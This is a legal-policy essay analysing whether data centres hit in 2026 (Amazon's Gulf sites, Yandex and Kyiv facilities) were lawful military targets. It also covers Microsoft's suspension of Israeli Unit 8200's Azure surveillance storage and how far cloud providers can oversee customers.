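American rules make it unlikely that the Pentagon's data was stored in Amazon's Gulf data centres. Cloud companies under contract to the Pentagon must keep its data in the United States, unless the data is on Defense Department premises or an authorised official permits an exception. Amazon's Gulf sites were not on American bases, so storing the data there would have required an exception. Klonowska and Schmitt do not know of one, and they suspect officials would have hesitated to grant it for classified data.

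The rule as they describe it covers storage, and a data centre can run an AI model without storing data. They therefore think any military use was more likely to involve running AI, since armies want short delays. That argument is strong for a system guiding a drone but weaker for an analyst using a language model, because distance adds little to the time a long answer takes.

According to Abuwasel, Iranian state media justified the strikes by citing American use of AI systems hosted on AWS, such as Claude. News organisations reported that the US military used Claude in the war, but this does not establish that the computing was done in Bahrain or the Emirates.

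The Gulf states' own forces may be more likely customers than the American military. Gulf governments increasingly require certain government services and sensitive public data to stay in the country, and defence contractors must often store their data locally to bid for work. Klonowska and Schmitt leave open the possibility that other armed forces kept data at the sites. They also conclude that Iran's bombardment started an international armed conflict with both the Emirates and Bahrain, whether or not Iran had a right to use force. There is no public evidence that the Emirati air defence command was running on Amazon's servers, but if it was, the American storage rule would not show that the sites were purely civilian.

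### The strikes under the targeting rules

Klonowska and Schmitt think a data centre used by an army would fairly easily count as contributing to military action. Storing intelligence, planning operations or running military AI there would each be enough.

Klonowska and Schmitt are more permissive on military advantage than Greipl and colleagues, who think that copies elsewhere can make a definite advantage hard to establish. Klonowska and Schmitt hold that destroying one of several copies still brings a definite advantage, but a small one, which counts for less when the attacker weighs it against civilian harm. The difference matters a great deal for cloud regions, which are designed to keep copies. On Klonowska and Schmitt's reading, most data centres with real military work in them are military objectives, and the protection of civilians depends mainly on proportionality.

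Iran's stated reason for the strikes made them harder to justify. According to Iranian media, the aim was "to identify the role" that the sites played in the enemy's military and intelligence work. Klonowska and Schmitt reply that an attacker must distinguish civilian objects from military objectives before it attacks. Taken literally, the statement means that Iran did not know what the sites were for, and in case of doubt the law presumes that they were civilian. Bombing a server hall also seems unlikely to reveal who had rented the servers.

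The wording may partly reflect the translation. The Intercept paraphrased the purpose as highlighting the sites' role, which would mean that Iran thought it already knew that role and was not admitting ignorance. Iran would still need evidence about these particular buildings, and it has published none.

Klonowska and Schmitt think it more likely that Iran attacked because the United States or others might have been using the sites. In that case, the legality of the strikes depends on how much doubt there was about that use. They treat doubt as a matter of degree. A commander must judge it in light of the value of the target, the chance of success and the harm to civilians if the information is wrong, and an attack made with too little certainty is indiscriminate.

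They conclude that the strikes violated the ban on attacking civilian objects if no military was using the data centres and none was almost certain to do so. If the sites were military objectives and Iran had good reason to think so, they find too few public facts for a final judgment on proportionality and precautions. That seems right because both Amazon's customer list and Iran's intelligence are secret, though Iran has the weaker case on the public record.

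Even if the data centres were in military use, few of the civilian losses would clearly count against the attack. Trouble reaching a bank account does not count unless it leads to physical harm such as severe hunger. Iran's case would be strongest under the American view of shared buildings and weakest under the ICRC's. Governments that treat data as an object would also count lost records if the loss was foreseeable. That loss was easier to foresee in April, because the Emirates region's earlier failure suggested what losing a second zone would do to Bahrain.

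The March damage in Bahrain may call for a different analysis. If the drone was aimed at another target nearby, the damage to the data centre was incidental, and the question is whether Iran expected that damage to be excessive. If Fars was right that Iran meant to hit the site, the rule is that directing an attack at a civilian object is unlawful even if the weapon misses.

The same test applies to the reported strike on Bank Sepah's data centre. If its servers processed Iranian soldiers' pay, Schmitt's looser standard might cover them, but the ICRC's probably would not. Iranian state ownership does not determine whether the test is met, just as Amazon's contracts with the Pentagon do not determine it for Bahrain.

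### The case that the sites were fair game

Some scholars think military customers make data centres targetable. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept that a centre used solely or primarily for military applications may be attacked, and that one supporting JWCC, the Pentagon's shared cloud contract, falls in that category. He also thought a data centre could become a target while it was training a model for current military operations, for example by improving how the model classifies objects, but that past training would not be enough.

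This argument is sound for a building that does JWCC work, but Amazon's share of the contract does not show that its Gulf buildings did any, and the Pentagon has regions reserved for its own use in the United States. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz told the same outlet that the legality of a strike depends on whether the specific facility is "genuinely serving" military operations at that moment. He added that the cloud is often opaque even to the companies that run it. That opacity makes Iran's lack of proof easier to understand, but the presumption of civilian status exists for cases where a building's use is in doubt.

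Abuwasel, a lawyer who litigates in the Emirates, argues that private technology becomes a legitimate target once armies use part of it. His main precedent is a 1923 arbitration in which the tribunal refused to compensate a British company whose telegraph cables the US Navy had cut during the 1898 war with Spain. He concludes that companies that lost property or data in the Gulf are very unlikely to get any compensation from Iran.

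The precedent gives Iran only limited support. The telegraph company's concessions required it to carry Spanish government messages, so its link to the enemy was documented, whereas Amazon's customers in the Gulf may have had no such link. The tribunal was also deciding who should pay, and it applied the law of 1898, long before states agreed on the present definition of a military objective.

A belligerent must also take feasible steps to protect civilians under its own control from enemy attack, and Klonowska and Schmitt suggest ways to do this for clouds. A state can keep military work out of shared data centres altogether, as South Korea does with a dedicated defence data centre. It can put classified data in physically separate buildings, or at least avoid placing military work beside hospital and bank records. If the Emirates, Bahrain or the United States unnecessarily mixed military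 and civilian workloads at Amazon's sites, they share responsibility for the risk to civilians, though that would not excuse an otherwise unlawful strike.

### Eighteen companies and their staff

The IRGC's list of 31 March included Palantir, Intel, Tesla, Microsoft and Google. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts?* (2026), the IRGC said that these companies were the main element in designing and tracking assassination targets. It also told people living within a kilometre of them to seek safety. A list of companies does not determine which buildings or people an enemy may attack, for the same reasons as in Ukraine's campaign against Wildberries. An evacuation warning does not change anyone's status either, so an employee who ignores it and goes to work is still a civilian.

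In the article, Feyza Gül Keskin Kalyon tested the threat against Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armies and has said more in public about its military work than most companies. The US military uses Palantir's Maven system to sift large amounts of data for possible targets. Unnamed sources told American newspapers and broadcasters that Palantir's systems had helped identify targets in Iran. Palantir says Maven makes no lethal decisions and that people choose and approve the targets.

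Most of the staff clearly keep their protection from attack. Human resources workers, data scientists doing general work and engineers who build Palantir's general AI infrastructure only add to an army's capacity, so any harm to Iran is too indirect to count as direct participation in hostilities. An employee who passes target information to forces about to strike meets the conditions for direct participation for as long as she is doing it.

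Keskin Kalyon's harder example is a software engineer who helps to operate Maven during the campaign against Iran but does not know which strikes will follow. She argues that he may be taking a direct part in hostilities, because his work prepares for the American targeting campaign, which is already under way. She relies on Nils Melzer, who held that someone training fighters for a planned attack can be participating without knowing its date.

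The comparison stretches Melzer's point. The trainer in his example is preparing people for one planned act, whereas a campaign may last months and include thousands of strikes. The ICRC's guidance requires a "concrete and coordinated tactical operation". If a whole campaign counted as one such operation, nearly everyone who keeps its software running could become a target, and the difference between using a weapon and maintaining one would largely disappear. An engineer who tunes the system for a particular night's strikes fits the guidance much better.

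Schmitt has proposed asking how critical a person's work is to the use of force, and has argued on that basis that some nuclear scientists may be targets. Keskin Kalyon rejects this test because a belligerent could apply it to any specialist whose skills an enemy badly needs. She also refuses to attribute a chief executive's support for a war to every employee. An engineer who maintains Palantir's hospital software has no part in the fighting, whatever the company's leaders say.

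The IRGC has offered no reason to think that a Google salesperson in Dubai or a Tesla mechanic takes part in hostilities, and an attack aimed at either would be unlawful. International humanitarian law also prohibits threats of violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians. Whether the list broke that rule depends on its purpose, and the IRGC could say it was warning people to stay away from buildings it believed it could lawfully attack.

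### Insurance and the Stargate campus

The Council on Foreign Relations noted in October that insuring assets in the Gulf had become more expensive. Ordinary property and business interruption policies often exclude war, so companies need separate war-risk cover. Abuwasel warns that cloud providers may also have to refund their customers. In 2017 Dubai's courts ruled against an aviation company that had cancelled a charter flight when Saudi Arabia closed its airspace during the Yemen war, because a company that signs a contract during a regional war should expect such disruption. That reasoning will be harder to apply to cloud contracts signed before February 2026. Amazon suspended the relevant billing in both regions.

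Amazon's shares rose by about 3 per cent after the strikes, and analysts expected customers to spend more on redundancy across several regions. Speakers at a forum in June said that major companies "aren't going to walk away" from the Gulf, Combs reported in *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (2026).

The Emirati government has revised its plan for AI data centres after the Iranian attacks, according to six people who spoke anonymously to Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The plan had been for a single campus of 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of capacity. Four of them said the project is now likely to become a network of data centres around the country.

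The first phase should go ahead with added protection. It is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, meant to serve the Emirati government and businesses. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named it as a potential target and included a map. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack during the war. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned and that the specifics were under continuous review. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a new plan.

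Spreading the buildings out would force an attacker to hit more of them. They would still be within range of Iranian drones, which have already reached the Emirates, so customers would still need copies abroad. Officials are also considering underground halls, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. If military work moved there and civilian work stayed elsewhere, an enemy would have less reason to attack the civilian buildings. The redesign also includes drone and missile interceptors, which may put data centres at greater risk, because an air defence battery is a military objective and placing one beside a data centre would give Iran a lawful target there.

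## Russian and Ukrainian strikes on each other's data centres, 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's data centres much more widely than Iran had attacked those in the Gulf, where most of the known targets belonged to one American company. Most of the operators hit in Russia and Ukraine were local firms that people relied on for internet access, email and payments. The damage is better documented than in the Gulf, partly because Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, published figures. There is very little public evidence about whether any of the buildings were used for military work.

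### Kyiv in September

Russian forces had hit Ukrainian telecommunications sites throughout the war. A strike in July 2026 damaged one of Kyiv's main data centres. Strikes in early September damaged two buildings of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest telecoms operator, without interrupting its service. A drone attack on 23 September damaged several facilities. Ukraine's digital ministry said that around 100,000 households in Kyiv and the surrounding region had internet problems afterwards (Antoniuk, 2026, *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers*).

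The length of the problems varied a lot between providers, which the ministry's figure does not show. Utels kept its core equipment in one data centre that lost power, but it reconnected most customers within about two hours. Pautina said the attack had hit several of its sites and nearly half its network had temporarily lost service. Crazy Network reported outages among customers in Vinnytsia and the Khmelnytskyi region, far outside Kyiv, and said the cause was a strike on a central traffic exchange, a building where internet providers connect their networks.

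On 25 September, Russian forces hit a Kyiv office building that housed a data centre of the telecoms company Datagroup, which said all its services kept running from backup sites. A day later they hit another office building in the city, which housed a Cosmonova data centre. That centre had to shut down, which interrupted the broadcasts of several television channels, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026).

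The number of Ukrainian data centres damaged is uncertain. Prime Minister Serhiy Koretskyi said that Russian attacks had damaged about ten data centres in Kyiv in September, and that Russia was hitting digital infrastructure as systematically as the energy system (Первак, in *У Києві у вересні через атаки РФ були пошкоджені близько 10 дата-центрів*). *Цифровой нокаут* (2026), an article in the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, claims that Russia has destroyed half of the data centres operating in Ukraine. Nobody has verified this, and the Ukrainian reports describe damage that companies could sometimes repair or work around within hours.

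Russia's defence ministry said it had hit a data centre in Dnipro on 2 December (Infox.ru, *Россия ударила по ЦОДу и логистическим центрам на Украине*, 2026). On 7 December it announced a strike on a data centre in Kharkiv belonging to the telecoms company Ukrtelecom (Sputnik, *Russia Strikes Data Center Providing Services to Ukrainian Forces*, 2026).

### Yandex in October

Ukraine began retaliating overnight on 7–8 October, when drones set fire to a Yandex data centre at Sasovo, in the Ryazan region south-east of Moscow. The site occupies part of a former machine tool factory. It held two of the three supercomputers that Yandex uses to train AI models, according to Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex*. Nobody was injured, but the whole site shut down.

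On 9 October, drones hit a Yandex data centre in an industrial park in the Kaluga region. Fire Point, the Ukrainian company that makes the drones, said they had disabled several modules of the site, which it called Yandex's largest, with a design capacity of 63 megawatts (Xinhua, *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities*, 2026). Yandex confirmed that part of the site's infrastructure was out of action. By Sunday 11 October, a third site, near Vladimir, was completely offline (Benson, *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, 2026).

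Ukrainian drones also struck a facility used by Sberbank, a large state-controlled bank that develops its own AI models, according to DIESL's *Data centre warfare* (2026), an analysis by three researchers at Aalto University in Finland.

### What failed

When the Sasovo data centre went offline, Yandex moved work to its other data centres. It said these were operating normally, but warned that customers might not be able to create new cloud resources. The monitoring group NetBlocks measured the connectivity of Yandex's network at around 70 per cent of normal (Antoniuk, 2026, *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*). This figure measures how reachable the network was, so it doesn't show how many services worked.

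During the day, the disruption spread from Yandex's file storage and documents to its email. It also affected the classified advertising site Avito, the mobile operator MegaFon, Russian Railways and T-Bank. Meduza suggests that some of these problems may have come from the attempt to redistribute the load after the fire. After the Vladimir strike, Yandex said that its remaining infrastructure was unstable and that its cloud was working in emergency mode (Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*).

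Drones hit three of Yandex's six large data centres in four days. If the work had been spread evenly, losing three sites completely would have doubled the load on each of the others. The real increase depends on the size of each site and on how much of Kaluga survived, but the extra load would explain why customers who had nothing at Sasovo also noticed the strikes.

Taxi and food delivery apps also failed outside Russia, in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, and users reported similar problems in Armenia, Belarus and Serbia, according to DIESL. The outages affected glucose monitors too, which people with diabetes use to track their blood sugar. Most of the other failures were inconvenient or expensive, but this kind could injure someone, and an attacker who could foresee the risk would have to take it into account.

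On 10 November, Yandex announced that it had restored access to 97.16 per cent of customer data in its cloud and that the other 2.84 per cent was permanently lost. It attributed the loss to critical equipment damage and to customers having no backups on the platform (Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026)). Yandex had long kept files in its cloud storage at several data centres, but customers were responsible for copying their virtual machines, the rented computers on which they run their own programs. They could pay Yandex for a backup service, arrange their own backups or go without.

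It is not entirely clear what the 2.84 per cent is a share of. Yandex's statement, as Meduza quotes it, refers to all customer data in Yandex Cloud, while *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (The Moscow Times, 2026) describes it as a share of the data that the strikes affected. If Meduza's version is right, customers at the damaged sites lost a larger share of their data. For example, if half of the cloud's data was at those sites, about 5.7 per cent of the data there would be lost. The percentage also measures volume, so the loss of a small company's only set of accounts would add much less to it than the loss of an archive of old video. Yandex has since changed its default backup settings, according to *Strikes on 20-petaflop supercomputers ignite foreign cloud migration* (Udinmwen, 2026).

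### Did the supercomputers survive?

The damage to Yandex's AI research is disputed. Computing specialists interviewed in mid-October thought fire and smoke had probably seriously damaged all three supercomputers, Chervonenkis, Lyapunov and Galushkin. Soot could have reached the electronics through cooling systems that draw in outside air. The specialists thought cleaning could take months, and replacing damaged Nvidia chips could take years because the chips are hard to obtain (Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026)).

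On 26 October, news broke that Yandex had said all three supercomputers were undamaged, that it had moved them to safer sites, and that they would resume training its language models once they were running again (EconoTimes' *Yandex Says Three Supercomputers Survived Data Center Attacks* (2026)). In mid-November, Udinmwen still described supercomputers as damaged.

Yandex has been able to inspect the machines, while the specialists were judging from a distance in the first days after the fires. But Yandex also has customers and shareholders to reassure. The best test will be whether it can train models as fast as before. Even if every chip survived, Yandex has lost the use of its main AI machines until the move is finished.

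### Why Russia had more to lose

The Aalto researchers Vili Lehdonvirta, Kaarlo Liukkonen and Jaakko Kilpi argue that Russia is probably more vulnerable than Ukraine to strikes on data centres. In the first months of the full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine's government urgently moved its core systems to American cloud providers, and the country's largest bank reportedly did the same. A missile that hits a server hall in Kyiv therefore can't destroy the main copy of their records.

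Russian law requires companies to keep Russians' personal data on servers inside the country, and foreign sanctions have made it hard for Russian companies to use services hosted abroad. This has given Yandex and a handful of other firms a captive market. Yandex now provides cloud hosting for more than 50,000 businesses, as well as search, maps, email, payments and taxis, and a few large data centres handle much of that work.

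Yandex's largest site, at 63 megawatts, makes up only about 1.5 per cent of Russia's total data-centre capacity, which the national grid operator puts at 4.2 gigawatts. But a large share of that total is cryptocurrency mining, whose machines are built for one narrow calculation and cannot run a bank's database. Yandex moved some work to three Russian competitors, VK Cloud, Selectel and K2Cloud, so there was some spare capacity. The Russian newspaper *Kommersant* estimated that replacing the damaged equipment would take around six months, with hardware prices at record highs.

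Russia is more exposed than Ukraine mainly in its stored data and the services that run on it. People need an internet connection to reach records in a foreign cloud, and Russia's strikes on Kyiv also damaged the equipment that provides one. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that people need the internet to get timely warnings of incoming missiles and drones. A Ukrainian household that loses its connection during an attack may be in more danger than a Russian one that loses its email, even if the Russian outage lasts longer and costs more.

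Moving data abroad also makes a country dependent on others, and according to the Aalto research, it requires allies the country can trust. Ukraine's records are harder for Russia to bomb, but American companies now hold them, and those companies or their government could cut off access.

### What the domain records show

The Aalto researchers also tried to measure who relies on Yandex, using the domain name system (DNS), the internet's public directory. Every organisation that receives email at its own domain has to publish a DNS record naming the servers its mail should go to. Researchers can read these records for thousands of domains without Yandex's help and count how many point to its servers.

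As of 2025, roughly 11 per cent of public-sector domains in Tajikistan and around 7 per cent in Kazakhstan appeared to use Yandex for email, as did about 6.5 per cent of private-sector domains in Belarus and 5 per cent in Uzbekistan. Yandex sells email together with office software, so organisations that lose their mail may also lose their files and calendars. Since 2022, Yandex use appears to have fallen in every country tracked except Russia, where it has risen.

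Only about 5 per cent of the Russian public-sector domains in the researchers' sample appeared to depend directly on Yandex for email or content delivery, the service that sends web pages to visitors. One of them, the national volunteering platform dobro.ru, was down when the researchers wrote. They conclude that most of the Russian state's critical systems are hosted elsewhere.

This is good evidence about email and public websites, but much weaker evidence about an organisation's internal systems. A ministry could receive email on its own servers and still keep its payroll at Yandex, and no public record would show it. The researchers acknowledge that intermediaries may hide some dependence, and that they do not know where the Russian state's own infrastructure is or how far it relies on Chinese clouds. A percentage of domains also gives a village school the same weight as a finance ministry.

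The records don't show whether Russia's armed forces used the Yandex sites either. An army that rented servers there would have no reason to list them in a public directory. The 5 per cent figure is a reason not to assume that the Russian state depends on Yandex, but it doesn't rule out military use of any particular building.

### What each side said

On 26 September, Russia's defence ministry said it was striking Ukrainian data centres because they "process and transmit intelligence data for the Ukrainian Armed Forces". It had earlier said that two Kyiv data centres, New-Telco and United DC, supported Ukraine's defence ministry and its intelligence and security agencies. Antoniuk notes that these claims could not be independently verified and that Ukraine had not confirmed that either site was hit. In December the Russian ministry said that the Ukrtelecom site provided communications to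 the Ukrainian armed forces.

If those claims are true, the buildings could count as contributing to military action. Ukraine's army probably uses some civilian networks. According to DIESL, soldiers use the internet to stay in touch with their families, and there are reports that it carries some tactical communications. Russia would still need evidence about each building and a definite military advantage from destroying it. That advantage is doubtful for some of the strikes, because any military service that switched to a backup site as smoothly as Datagroup's civilian services did would have lost very little.

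Yuri Knutov, a Russian military commentator, offered a fuller defence in Rossiyskaya Gazeta. He said that Ukraine runs its war with Palantir's Maven system, and that the intelligence passes through servers in Kyiv on its way to a main data centre abroad. He gave no evidence that any of the struck buildings held those servers. By his own account, the main data centre was beyond Russia's reach, and hitting the Kyiv servers would help Russia only until Ukraine could send the data another way.

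The ministry's own publicity also fits badly with its claim that commanders were targeting intelligence systems. On 27 September it posted a picture of a drone with the caption "Digital detox" and the comment "Mandatory!". The post reads like a joke about depriving the public of the internet, which isn't a military advantage, though one post does not establish why commanders chose a target.

Sybiha replied that Ukraine's data centres are critical civilian infrastructure and not a military target. That is too broad as a general claim, but it may well be true of the buildings Russia hit.

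Ukraine's leaders said less about what the Yandex sites were doing. President Zelensky told journalists that Russia had been hitting Ukrainian data centres and was still doing so, and added, "We hit back. I can't give you all the details." Andriy Kovalenko, a former official who led Ukraine's work against disinformation, wrote that Ukraine could do the same to Russia. Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox’* (2026) and Benson's account present Ukraine's strikes as retaliation. Benson adds that Ukraine has been trying to damage the Russian economy by hitting infrastructure that Russia's largest businesses need.

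Neither retaliation nor economic damage makes a data centre a military objective. The economic argument depends on the American "war-sustaining" doctrine, which most states reject. Ukraine would have a better case if it could show that the Russian military rented servers at the sites or that the supercomputers were training models for weapons. Zelensky's remark about details is consistent with Ukraine having such intelligence. The machines' capacity for military work would not be enough under Schmitt's test.

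OBrien (2026) argues in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* that the Yandex strikes almost certainly indicate what belligerents will come to see as effective and legitimate targets. He may be right about effectiveness. He also takes Russian efforts to play down the strikes as a sign that Russia is worried, but officials would probably say the same if the damage really were minor. On the separate question of legitimacy, Milanovic and Schmitt compare the two governments' legal cases in *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (2026).

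### Answering in kind

A belligerent reprisal is an act that would normally break the law of war, but that one side commits to make the enemy stop its own violations. Reprisals were once the main way to enforce that law. Where the law still allows them, the enemy must have committed a serious violation first, and other ways of stopping it must have failed. The side planning the reprisal must normally give a warning, and the decision must be made at the highest level of government. The response must be proportionate to the violation, must not be taken for revenge, and must end as soon as the enemy complies.

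Article 52 of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks on civilian objects, including in reprisal. Some governments have resisted this rule, and Britain reserved a limited right to respond in kind when it ratified the protocol. Russia and Ukraine are both parties without such a reservation, so neither may attack a civilian data centre in retaliation for an attack on its own.

The ban exists because a Russian strike on Cosmonova does not change what the servers at Sasovo do, and because a strike in reply harms people who did not break the law. They include a Kyrgyz taxi driver whose app stopped working and a small firm that had not paid for backups.

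Calling an attack retaliation does not make it unlawful either. If the Kaluga site was serving the Russian military, Ukraine was entitled to attack it whatever its motive, subject to the rules on proportionality and precautions. The law of reprisals matters only if the site was civilian, and in that case the treaty forbids the attack.

Governments have been reluctant to apply this rule to the side they support. When Russia and Ukraine exchanged large strikes on each other's cities around New Year 2024, the UN Security Council discussed Russia's attack one day and Ukraine's response the next. The American representative called for the protection of civilians on all sides but did not directly address what Ukraine had done. The British representative said that anyone seeking to assign blame for the Russian deaths should start with Putin (Lieber Institute's *Retaliatory Warfare and International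 Humanitarian Law*). The rules on targeting apply to both sides, even though Putin started the war.

Russia has made the same argument about its own strikes. Asked about the attacks on Ukraine's power system, Putin said, "Yes, we are doing this. But who started it?", and mentioned the strike on the Crimean bridge (Lieber Institute's *Reprisals in International Humanitarian Law* (2023)). Each side can nearly always find an earlier attack to answer, which is one reason the protocol does not allow the exception. International Criminal Court judges nevertheless issued arrest warrants in 2024 for senior Russian commanders and a former defence minister over missile strikes on the electricity grid, according to an Associated Press report in the Star Tribune. A prosecutor could examine strikes on data centres in the same way, though proving that a given server hall was civilian would be harder, because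 few people outside the operator know who its customers were.

Ukraine's strikes also did not stop Russia's. Russia's defence ministry was still announcing attacks on data centres in December, two months after the strike on Sasovo. Nobody outside Russia's command can tell whether it would have hit more of them without the Yandex strikes.

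## Microsoft, Google and Amazon as suppliers to the Israeli military

Almost nobody outside Amazon and Yandex knows which customers were using the data centers that Iran and Ukraine bombed. Far more is public about what the Israeli military stored on Microsoft's servers, because internal documents leaked and Israeli intelligence officers talked to journalists. Microsoft then cut off part of the service, a rare case that shows how much a cloud company can find out about an army's work and what it can do about it.

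### The review of spring 2025

Microsoft sells the Israeli Ministry of Defence software, professional services, AI services such as translation, and storage and computing on Azure, its cloud platform. Journalists reported that these sales had risen sharply during the war in Gaza, and some Microsoft employees began to protest. In a statement on 15 May 2025, Microsoft (2025) said it had carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm to gather more facts. It said they had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, and no breach of the company's terms of service.

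Microsoft also confirmed that it had given Israel limited emergency help to rescue hostages in the weeks after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, and said it had refused some requests. The Associated Press's *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025) treated the statement as an acknowledgement that Microsoft had sold advanced AI to the military during the war. According to eWeek's *Was Microsoft Tech Used to Harm People in Gaza?*, critics were unconvinced by the review, and Microsoft did not name the outside firm.

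Microsoft said it could not see how customers use its software on their own servers, or see into the ministry's government cloud, which runs on contracts with other providers. The conclusion had another weakness that Microsoft did not mention in its statement. Interviews and documents reveal what employees knew and wrote down, but a customer's files could contain much that employees neither knew about nor recorded.

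### A million calls an hour

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published an investigation based on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Unit 8200, Israel's rough equivalent of the American National Security Agency, had stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

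Before that, Unit 8200 could store the calls of tens of thousands of people it regarded as suspects. Its commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to track everyone, because young Palestinians unknown to the security services had carried out a wave of stabbings in 2015, but the unit did not have enough room on military servers. In late 2021 Sariel met Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, near Seattle. Engineers from both organisations then worked together almost daily on a separate, customised area within Azure. Sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour".

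The leaked documents suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. The journalists equated the 11,500 terabytes to roughly 200 million hours of audio, which illustrates the scale but isn't a count of calls. The conversion implies about 128 kilobits per second, the quality of an ordinary music file, and phone recordings usually take up less space. Dozens of army units buy Azure services, and the documents don't show how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200.

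Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Sources also said the recordings often led to arrests in the West Bank. These are the most serious claims in the story, and they rest on anonymous testimony, while the documents support the account of the storage itself. If the testimony is right, the servers in the Netherlands, which was not at war, were contributing to military action in the sense Klonowska and Schmitt describe for the Gulf.

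Microsoft replied that its work with the unit was about cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes, and that it had never been aware of the surveillance. The Israeli military first said that its agreements with civilian companies were legally supervised. After publication, it said that Microsoft was not working with it "on the storage or processing of data" and never had been, a denial that is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft later found.

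### What Microsoft switched off

Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling on 15 August to examine the new allegations. On 25 September its president told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting", including information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore decided to "cease and disable" specified subscriptions, including some for cloud storage and AI services.

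Smith cited as the reason the company's standard terms, which prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. He referred to the customer only as a unit within the ministry, but GeekWire and others identified it as Unit 8200. He also said Microsoft would continue its work protecting Israel's cybersecurity.

The cut affected only a small part of the relationship. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a filing by shareholders who want closer checks, counts at least 635 active subscriptions with the Israeli military. Nobody has published a full breakdown of their uses, and some may be for email or office software.

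According to the filing, Microsoft found that Israel stored mass surveillance data in its cloud, which is a stronger claim than Smith made. Microsoft found signs in its own records that were consistent with the reporting, but nobody opened the files. Covington finished its work after September, and its factual findings did not change, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026. The summary is a few pages long and does not address the recordings' alleged role in airstrikes or, as The Decoder pointed out, staff departures at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary.

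### What a cloud provider can see

Microsoft's investigators had financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Such records can show how many terabytes a customer stores and in which country, which AI services it uses, and how much it pays. They also contain whatever the customer told the sales team and engineers. They don't show whether an audio file is a recording of a suspect, a random teenager or a training lecture.

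Smith presented the limit as Microsoft's own rule. He wrote that the company does not access customers' content "in this type of investigation" because customer privacy is a principle and the business depends on customers' trust. A cloud provider may be technically able to read some of the data on its machines, unless the customer encrypts it and alone holds the keys. The limit was therefore mainly a matter of policy, and a company could write different terms into its contracts.

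Letting cloud providers read everything their customers store would be a bad idea. The same cloud holds medical records and bank accounts, and a provider with the right to read an army's files would soon face governments demanding that it read other people's. An intelligence agency would also encrypt its data or move it elsewhere.

A duty to monitor can still be useful without access to content, because the business records contained several warnings. The customer was an agency whose job is to intercept communications. According to +972 Magazine, the agency told Microsoft that it planned to move up to 70 per cent of its data to Azure, including top secret material. One intelligence source said that staff at the Israeli subsidiary heard that the agency had run out of space and that the files were audio, and that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Any one of these facts could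 be innocent, but together they were a good reason to ask the customer what the files were.

Microsoft more or less did this in the end, but in reverse order, disabling the services first and then giving the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms. The company needed only enough evidence to shift the burden to the customer, not proof of what was in the files. That standard is reasonable for a spy agency's archive, where an interruption is unlikely to hurt civilians, but a supplier should ask the customer to show compliance before disabling a system that an army's hospitals rely on.

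The spring review shows the risk of relying on general checks. It also used interviews and documents, and it found nothing. A few months later, investigators with a specific allegation about one unit found supporting evidence in the same kind of material. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources outside Microsoft had information that the company "could not access". The shareholders' proposal, published by IPJC (2026), a Catholic social justice group, concludes that Microsoft may be unable to identify other serious violations. That seems fair for violations that no journalist or employee has reported.

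Some Microsoft employees may also have had relevant knowledge that did not reach headquarters. In its June summary, Microsoft promises closer oversight of security clearances outside the United States. An employee with an Israeli clearance may know what a project is for but be legally unable to tell a manager in Seattle. Microsoft has not said that this happened with Unit 8200, but it is hard to see why else a report on the case would mention clearances.

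The other promised changes are stricter reviews before signing national security contracts, new reviews when a conflict or project changes, clearer guidance for staff, and a portal where employees can report misuse anonymously. They are sensible and address questions a provider can answer without opening files. But the summary gives no deadlines for most of them and doesn't explain what would trigger a suspension.

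### Where the recordings went

The Israeli military had seven weeks between the Guardian's first article and Microsoft's decision. In September 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of that article and planned to put them on Amazon Web Services. Microsoft's June summary refers to public reports that the ministry "apparently planned" a transfer to a competing cloud, without naming it. If the reports are right, the storage Microsoft shut off was already largely empty, though the unit still lost the AI services that went with it.

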